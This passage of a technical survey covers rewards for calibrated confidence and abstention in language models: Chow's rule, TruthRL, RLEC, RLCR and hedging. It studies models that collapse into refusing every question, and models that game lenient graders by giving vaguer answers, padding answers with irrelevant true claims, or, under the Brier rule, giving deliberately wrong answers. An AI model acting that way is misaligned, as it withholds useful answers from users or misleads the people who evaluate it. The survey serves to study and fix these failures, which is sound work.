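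*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* adds random noise to the model's scores for the options, rewards the resulting probabilities with a proper rule, and reduces the noise during training. This optimizes a smoothed version of the scoring rule, which approaches the rule itself as the noise disappears. With four noisy draws per question, subtracting their average reward shrinks the expected update to three quarters of its size, the same (n − 1)/n factor that Bereket and Leskovec derived.

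## Rewards that let the model abstain

When a model reports a well-calibrated confidence of 0.3, the reader knows that the answer is probably wrong, but the model has still given it. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a developer may prefer the model to write "I don't know". The usual reward for this is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty for an error.

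### The payoff and its threshold

A model that answers with success probability p earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

and a model that abstains earns 0. Answering is therefore worth more when p is above the risk threshold

t = λ/(1 + λ).

To set the threshold at t, a designer sets λ = t/(1 − t). Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between recognition errors and rejections. The table gives the average reward for answering at three penalties.

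| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Answering at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Other reward schemes produce the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) assigns 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so the average reward for answering is p − t. Another version assigns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and partial credit of t for an abstention. A perfectly rational model would behave identically under all these schemes, but their rewards differ in scale, which affects training.

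In the convex-function picture, the best expected reward is E(p) = max(0, (1 + λ)p − λ), which is flat up to t and then rises linearly. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. It is a V-shaped rule, meaning that it rewards the model only for knowing which side of a single cut-off its success probability lies on. With λ = 3, a model gains nothing by knowing whether that probability is 0.80 or 0.99. Mistakes close to the threshold also make little difference, since answering at p = 0.74 instead of abstaining lowers the expected reward by only 0.04.

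### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this payoff central to the debate about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state as fact. They argued that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A later version appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

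Part of the argument is about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The rest of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Grading by accuracy encourages guessing, as the correctness reward does. Only one of the ten influential evaluations the researchers examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its grading guide could score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

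Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The o4-mini model has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05.

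Some evaluations already penalize errors. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests knowledge across many fields, uses λ = 1. So does the "net score" that Kalai and colleagues cite from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the more than 36 models on AA-Omniscience had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

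A fixed penalty of 1 does not suit every use, however, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The table shows the average score before and after adding this step.

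| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

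Under ordinary accuracy grading, the consistency check lowers every model's score, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When errors are penalized and the question states the scoring, the check raises every score. The penalty is enough to reverse the developer's decision even when the scoring isn't stated, as the second column of scores shows. Stating the scoring also lets one model handle both kinds of grading. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. They could do this only because the question made clear that guessing was welcome.

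They also acknowledge the drawback that real users rarely say how confident they want the model to be. A test that doesn't state its scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, and it could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be.

### Models often ignore a stated penalty

The proposal depends on models adjusting to the stated penalty, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

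Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got a more negative result. They told 11 leading models the penalty λ for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. Raising λ from 1 to 100 barely changed the models' behavior. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. At λ = 100, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions and right on the rest averages −9.1 points per question. The researchers conclude that prompts cannot override training that favors any answer over none. The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast with SimpleQA, since models may be better at recognizing when they lack an obscure fact than at detecting a mistake in a finished calculation.

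*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarizes several related experiments. In RiskEval, the models' abstention rate hardly varied with the stated penalty, but scores improved when the researchers later applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence. In a multiple-choice experiment, leading models refused more often under higher penalties but fell short of the best policy. They made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. Both results suggest that models have usable confidence estimates but fail to use them well when deciding whether to answer.

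A third experiment, I-CALM, found models far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference is rational. With an abstention reward of a and an error penalty of λ, the confidence threshold for answering is (a + λ)/(1 + λ). Starting from a = 0 and λ = 1, adding 0.1 to the abstention reward raises the threshold by 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it by about 0.024. Wording probably also explains some of the difference.

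*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which gave models a confidence threshold instead of a penalty, shows that wording can matter a great deal. A prompt the researchers used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. An instruction that needs this much tuning is a weak safeguard, which is the main argument for training models to abstain.

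### Training with abstention as an action

The most direct method is to use the three scores, for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, as the reward in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO and λ = 1, which makes the rewards 1, 0 and −1. An abstention then has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, because the group's average reward is negative, and a negative advantage when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The algorithm thus applies the threshold of 0.5 to the share of correct answers in each group. A comparison model trained with a binary reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely.

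The table gives averages over four tests of factual knowledge, for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents and for Qwen2.5-7B without them. The last column is the remainder.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, without documents | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
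| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL lowered the Llama model's share of correct answers by 7.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time, up from 52% with the binary reward. TruthRL didn't bring the Llama model without documents up to the threshold on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four tests. The model answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

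Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of the penalty λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

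On competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B, the trade-off was gentler. The model trained with λ = 0 was wrong on 11.4% of problems. With λ = 1, it was wrong on 6.25% and right on 87.6%, about one percentage point less than with no penalty. With λ = 10, it was wrong on 2.75% but abstained on 34%. From these figures, the three models would average about 0.77, 0.81 and 0.60 with a penalty of 1 per error, and −0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 with a penalty of 10, so the model trained with the matching penalty does best in both cases.

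Abstentions can also show which puzzles need more computation. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to the most cautious model and passed it to the next whenever a model abstained. This method reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but a trained model may respond mainly to its average accuracy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports such a case. The starting model was right on 70.1% of a set of problems when it answered, so the break-even penalty for answering was λ = 2.34 on average. With a penalty 1.25 times as large, which requires p above about 0.75, the model still answered 94% of problems. Its average accuracy had risen past 0.75 within 40 training steps, and from then on answering every problem gave a positive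 average reward. On held-out problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, it abstained only 11% of the time. With a penalty four times the break-even value, answering requires p above 0.90. Accuracy reached only 0.77 to 0.80, and the model stopped answering altogether by step 80.

### How training can end in refusing everything

Che and colleagues explain such collapses. Let the model answer with probability a, and let training adjust a score v, with a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Write m = (1 + λ)p − λ for the average reward for answering. The expected reward is then a·m, and its slope with respect to v is

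a(1 − a)·m.

Many training setups also include a penalty on how far the model moves from its original version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers rely on this penalty to prevent drastic changes. Its slope with respect to v is

β·a(1 − a)·(v − v₀),

where v₀ is the original score and β the strength of the penalty. Both slopes contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. When a model has almost stopped answering, the reward for good answers and the pull back toward the original model have both nearly vanished.

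A model can reach that state only if abstaining is an action, answering everything loses reward on average, and questions share the parameters that control answering. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2, with λ = 4.5, so t = 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The ideal policy answers only the easy half. But making the model less willing to answer in general gains far more reward on the hard questions than it loses on the easy ones, so early training pushes in that direction. By the time the model could learn to tell the two groups apart, both slopes are close to zero. The collapse would not occur if each question had its own score v.

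Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the training curve looks like progress. A developer would have to track the share of questions answered to notice the problem.

Group normalization makes the problem worse when answers become rare. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, for any λ. The penalty cancels as described earlier, so the threshold moves to 0.5. With λ = 4.5, the algorithm then encourages answering when p is between 0.5 and 0.82, where the reward was supposed to discourage it.

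To test the theory on language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything lost reward, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost its knowledge. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed low for about 6,000 steps, but then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65.

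These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the mixture of questions to satisfy their condition, used one family of models, and made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions were probably easy enough that answering earned positive reward on average. The second reason is uncertain, because the Qwen model in TruthRL got only 28.6% of test questions right without documents after training with the binary reward. If its training questions were similar, answering all of them would have lost reward on average, yet the model still answered about a third.

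The results in Reinforced Hesitation fit the theory better. The puzzle model trained without a penalty reached an accuracy of about 0.84, below the thresholds of 0.91 for λ = 10 and 0.95 for λ = 20. The models trained with these two penalties both nearly stopped answering, and only the one with λ = 10 recovered.

### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and users differ in how much risk they accept. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model that follows a threshold t given in the prompt. For each training question, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, told the model the scoring rule, and penalized a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). They call this explicit risk thresholding.

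Training a single model on many thresholds, with t given in the prompt, failed in preliminary runs of up to 60 steps. The rates of refusal and error hardly depended on t. The model refused too often at t = 0, where it should always answer, and was overconfident at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on many thresholds at once. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a single model with λ in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as λ increased, and it did not match the separately trained models.

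RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, was the first to make a single model follow such targets clearly. Besides leaving out the division by the standard deviation, it multiplies all three payments by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number that the designer chooses. A correct answer then earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one −t(1 − t)^(b−1), and an abstention 0. The average reward for answering is

(1 − t)^(b−1)·(p − t),

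which is positive exactly when p is above t, whatever the value of b. The choice of b changes only how strongly each target influences training.

| Target t | b = 0: correct / wrong | b = 0.5: correct / wrong | b = 1: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 / −0.11 | +0.95 / −0.11 | +0.90 / −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.71 / −0.71 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.32 / −2.85 | +0.10 / −0.90 |

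With b = 0, questions with high targets dominate the updates. With b = 1, the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer is always 1, so a group without abstentions gives the same advantages whatever the target, and the model learns nothing about the target from it. Removing the division was meant to fix this problem. He and colleagues therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, to get a strong signal early and stable updates later.

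They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions. The targets ranged from 0 to 0.9. The target was 0 in a tenth of cases, where an abstention counted as a wrong answer. Including low targets may also have protected the method from collapse, because answering every question earns reward at those targets.

Averaged over eight tests, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a correctness reward, TruthRL or explicit risk thresholding hardly changed with the target. On competition mathematics, RLEC responded smoothly to targets only 0.01 apart, even up to 0.95, which was beyond its training range. Raising the target from a low value removed many wrong answers and almost no correct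 ones.

But 81% falls short of the requested 90%, and most of the shortfall comes from difficult tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the model's accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target. Training on mathematics and on questions with supporting text evidently did not teach it to recognize which facts it lacks.

The ablations support the main idea more than they support the schedule. The abstention curves for different targets nearly coincided when the division by the standard deviation was restored, and they also coincided when b was fixed at 1. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix explicit risk thresholding. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to separate the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, the separation appeared only after about 400 steps, yet the final model met its targets more closely than the one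 trained with the schedule and earned a higher average reward. He et al. preferred the schedule because its model was more accurate when it had to answer, at 57.4% against 57.2% over all questions. Each setting was trained only once, so this difference is too small to show which is better.

### Reporting confidence and applying a threshold afterwards

Alternatively, the model always answers and states a confidence c, and a program withholds the answer whenever c is below t. Wu and colleagues turned to this design after their first one failed. They averaged the abstention payoff over all thresholds. If the thresholds are evenly spread, this gives the correctness reward plus the Brier rule, which is the reward used in RLCR. On a hard mathematics test, averaging over thresholds improved their 4-billion-parameter model's log ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for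 GPT-5.

Che and colleagues recommend the same design to fix collapse. Under the Brier rule, the slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c). At c = 0 the slope is still 2p, so a model that reports too little confidence can always raise its expected reward by reporting more. When the model writes its confidence as text, a vanishing factor like a(1 − a) returns, but models usually start out overconfident and so stay far from c = 0. They also advise giving correctness more weight than the Brier rule, because at equal weights the reward is flat where both p and c are zero.

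When the researchers trained their small model this way on the mixture that had caused the collapse, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. But in these runs the researchers computed confidence from the model's internal state with a simple linear function, so they did not test confidence that the model writes out.

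He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, which does use written confidence. They trained both without dividing by the standard deviation and tested them at ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall in the table is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the target. At target t, the score is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and the table gives its average over the targets. All figures pool the questions from the eight tests.

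| Model | Method | Accuracy when always answering | Shortfall (lower is better) | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC seems to meet its accuracy targets better than RLCR at both model sizes, but for the small model this is probably an artifact. The researchers count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that never states a confidence of 0.9 or more has a shortfall of 0.9 at the highest target. This adds 0.090 to the average over ten targets. RLCR's shortfall is 0.090 overall and on four of the eight tests, including grade-school mathematics, where it was right 93% of the time. A model that withholds every answer hasn't missed an accuracy target, so without this convention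 RLCR's shortfall would be close to zero. The small RLCR model was underconfident at the top of the scale, but it still earned the higher score.

With the larger model, RLEC leads because of the factual tests. It scored −0.015 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −0.173 for RLCR, and −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with −0.311. RLCR was slightly ahead on competition mathematics and both science tests. With the small model, RLCR did better on the two factual tests as well. Because this pattern reverses with model size and each model was trained only once, it is weak evidence of which design is better at recognizing missing knowledge. The two larger models had similar error rates when they answered equal shares of the questions.

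Mohamadi and colleagues also compared abstention training with an RLCR-style model that reported confidence. The two performed equally well when errors carried no penalty, and abstention training did better at every other penalty, especially high ones. But the researchers trained a separate abstention model for each penalty and compared these with a single RLCR-style model.

The clearest advantage of RLEC is fine control over when the model abstains. The RLCR model gave all its confidence values to one decimal place, although the prompt allowed more. Thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 therefore withhold the same answers, and no threshold can separate the answers that share the highest value. Of the two larger models, the one trained with RLEC could also abstain more often than the RLCR model ever did, which is useful where errors have very serious consequences. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement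 Learning* (2026) instead trains reported confidence to let through as many answers as possible at a chosen level of risk, and adds a reward for varied values so that the model does not fall back on a few round numbers.

When a model reports its confidence, a hospital and a search engine can apply different thresholds to the same response, and a reviewer can start with the least certain answers. With RLEC, a new target requires a new response, and the user learns only that the model answered rather than abstained. Reporting confidence is therefore safer for a developer who does not know in advance how serious an error will be, provided the model uses enough distinct confidence values near the thresholds that matter.

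## Hedging in the stated confidence and in the answer

Hedging can mean three things. A model may report 0.5 confidence because it cannot tell whether its answer is right, and this needs no correction. It may report 0.5 on every question even though it could tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones, which a strictly proper scoring rule already discourages. Or it may replace a precise answer with a vaguer one, such as a year instead of a date, and report high confidence in that. Vague answers are a harder problem because strictly proper rules can reward them.

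### Honest and uninformative confidence

A single response with a confidence of 0.5 does not reveal whether the model could have said more. The difference appears only over many questions, and a decomposition of the Brier score measures it. Group the answers by stated confidence. Group k contains a share wₖ of all answers, each with confidence cₖ, and a share aₖ of them is correct. Let A be the accuracy over all answers. By the earlier formula for answers that share one confidence, the average squared error in group k is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The average of aₖ over the groups is A, and the average of aₖ² is A² plus the variance of aₖ, so

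Brier score = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first sum is miscalibration. The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term is base-rate uncertainty, the score of a model that always reports its overall accuracy.

The table applies this to four models. Each model answers half its questions correctly and uses each of its confidence levels equally often. Models A and B come from the earlier example of calibration and discrimination.

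| Model | Stated confidence | Share correct at that confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.8 | 100% or 0% | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.95 or 0.05 | 80% or 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Model A has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, yet it scores worse than both Model C and Model D, even though Model D's confidence is too extreme. If Model A had the same information as Model C, it would lose 0.09 per question under the Brier rule by reporting 0.5 throughout. A developer who looked only at ECE would see no difference between A and C, and would prefer A to D.

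For published results, a rough version of this analysis needs only the accuracy A and the Brier score. Subtracting the Brier score from A(1 − A) gives resolution minus miscalibration, which is the model's gain over a constant report. The table shows this gain for results from Damani and colleagues, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, and Wu and colleagues. In DDXPlus, the model gives diagnoses from a short description of a patient. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

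| Model | Test | Accuracy | Score of a constant report | Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B with RLCR | DDXPlus | 55% | 0.248 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B with correctness plus Brier | BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.239 | 0.161 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5 | BeyondAIME | 68.0% | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BeyondAIME | 54.4% | 0.248 | 0.387 | −0.139 |

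The model trained on DDXPlus has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence is barely more useful than a constant 0.55. This doesn't prove that the model withheld what it knew, because the brief patient descriptions may not show which diagnoses are more likely to be right. GPT-5's gain is small for a different reason. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, but miscalibration cancelled most of the benefit.

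### Why a vaguer answer earns more

Since a language model chooses its own answer, a reward whose E(p) rises with p pays it more for any answer that is more likely to count as correct. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a person's exact date of birth correctly and a 90% chance of giving the right year. Under the correctness reward plus the Brier rule, E(p) = p², so answering with the year raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.81. The same switch can replace an abstention. With a penalty of 3 for errors, the exact date loses 0.6 on average and the year earns 0.6. (The Brier rule alone favors vagueness only when p is above one half. Below that, its best expected reward rises as p falls, which can make deliberately wrong answers pay.)

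Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that accuracy can favor coarse answers and overlook what they leave out. Extending this point to calibration rewards is an inference from the formulas. The HotpotQA experiments with RLCR could not have revealed the problem, because Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. Mathematics problems with one numerical answer offer similar protection against coarse answers. The risk lies in open questions with a lenient grader, one that would accept "1879" as Einstein's date of birth.

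Models can gain a lot of accuracy by giving less precise answers. Ellinger and Groh asked four models when and where prominent people were born and died, and counted coarser answers as correct if they were true. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, got 38.4% of dates right. When the researchers cut its more precise answers down to the year, accuracy rose to 74.5%. For the even smaller LFM2.5-1.2B, cutting dates down to the century raised accuracy from 13.8% to 87.1%. On other kinds of questions, they compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author". They ranked a correct answer above no answer, no answer above a wrong one, and the more precise of two correct answers above the other. The generic answers still beat each model more often than they lost to it.

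*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test with reinforcement learning, although the training did not target stated confidence. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers, using a program that split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

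| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the first two rewards, the answers became more accurate and contained more supported claims, but GPT-4o rated them lower. The model had added general truths with little bearing on the question. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Counting supported claims made the problem worse because a count doesn't measure how much each claim tells the reader.

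The researchers also warn that rewarding precision leads to much shorter answers, but this ablation shows no such effect. The formula may explain why. The reward was F/(T + 1) for an answer with F supported claims out of T, so one supported claim alone earned 0.5 and nine earned 0.9. This favors longer answers as long as the extra claims are supported.

### Rewards for information

An obvious remedy is to pay more for a more precise answer. Ellinger and Groh define a score that does this. A wrong answer scores −1, no answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores

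G = log(prior uncertainty / remaining uncertainty) / log(prior uncertainty / uncertainty at the finest level).

For dates, the prior uncertainty is 1,000 years, so naming the correct day scores 1, the correct year 0.54 and the correct century 0.18. If an answer has probability p of being correct and scores G when it is, its expected score is p(1 + G) − 1. Answering therefore beats abstaining when p is above 1/(1 + G), which is 0.5 for a day, 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century.

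| Answer | p | Correctness | Correctness plus Brier | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Century | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The first two rewards favor naming only the century, while the information score favors naming the year. The year includes most of what the model knows and omits the part it is likely to get wrong.

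Ellinger and Groh used this score for evaluation and trained their models by imitation. For each question about a person, they sampled 20 answers and took the most precise value on which at least 16 agreed. The model learned to give that value, or to write "I don't know" if too few answers agreed. The table compares the trained model's average information score for dates with the untrained model's score, and with the score of the untrained model's answers when all are cut down to one fixed level of precision. Ellinger and Groh chose that level afterwards to maximize the test score.

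| Model | Untrained | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The fixed level, the blunter method, had the highest accuracy for all four models, but training did clearly better on the information score for two of them. Training also taught all four to be vaguer more often on questions where the original model had been less confident. Gemma's results show a weakness of using agreement as a guide, because twenty samples can agree on a false answer. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the trained version lost 1,103 comparisons with the original, and in 916 of these it had given a wrong answer where the original abstained.

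In longer texts, a program can adjust each claim separately. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a draft into claims and ask the model for its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the program keeps the most specific one whose confidence exceeds a threshold. This improved the trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 35.6% compared with deleting doubtful claims. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) reports that adjusting claims raised the share with supporting evidence from 92.3% to 98.7% and kept 94% of the specific content, compared with 63% when withholding whole answers.

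Open-ended questions have no ready scale like the one from day to century, so a reward needs some other measure of usefulness. Chen and colleagues' relevance reward uses a model to judge whether the answer improves on a reference answer. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite failure, in which rewards for covering a checklist led to long answers padded with needless or false content. Its reward also requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, this reward raised the win rate against the original model from 22.1% to 74.1%.

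### Several answers with a probability for each

A model can also express partial knowledge by naming several precise possibilities. In an example from *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. A doctor learns more from this than from the answer "a lung disease" with a confidence of 0.95.

To train this behavior, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. If the model honestly reports an answer's success probability p, that answer adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model can't gain by giving deliberately wrong answers. An answer at p = 0.9 adds 0.87 and one at p = 0.6 adds 0.52, so a lenient grader would still encourage vague answers, because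 they are more likely to be marked correct.

On DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can be correct, the trained model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set and used 510 tokens. Three separate responses from a single-answer RLCR model gave an average of 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. But the trained model's first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

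The method was less successful on a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Each question has one correct answer, and the model's three answers included it only 27% of the time. The three confidences should therefore have added up to about 0.27 on average, but the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model, and the ECE of the whole set was 0.44. Totals of exactly 1 on every question would have given a set ECE of about 0.73, so some totals were evidently below 1. The Brier rule rewards a smaller total, but exploration during training did not correct this tendency.

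Summing confidence across answers can also reveal overconfidence in models that give one answer at a time. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be correct, the total should not exceed 1. A model that reports 0.8 for each of two rival answers overstates its confidence by at least 0.6 in total. Developers can run this check without an answer key.

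After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the totals clustered tightly around 1 on that dataset. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, but stayed much closer to it than those of a model trained on correctness alone. However, a total of 1 indicates overconfidence when the correct answer may not be among those sampled, as in the experiment with three answers.

### Confidence in single claims and sentences

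A single confidence score for a long response doesn't show which part is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution. Because they had labels only for the final answer, they combined the step confidences into one number, trying two ways of doing so, and applied the correctness reward plus the Brier rule to the result.

- The product treats the steps as independent. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The response as a whole can then be well calibrated although every step is overconfident.
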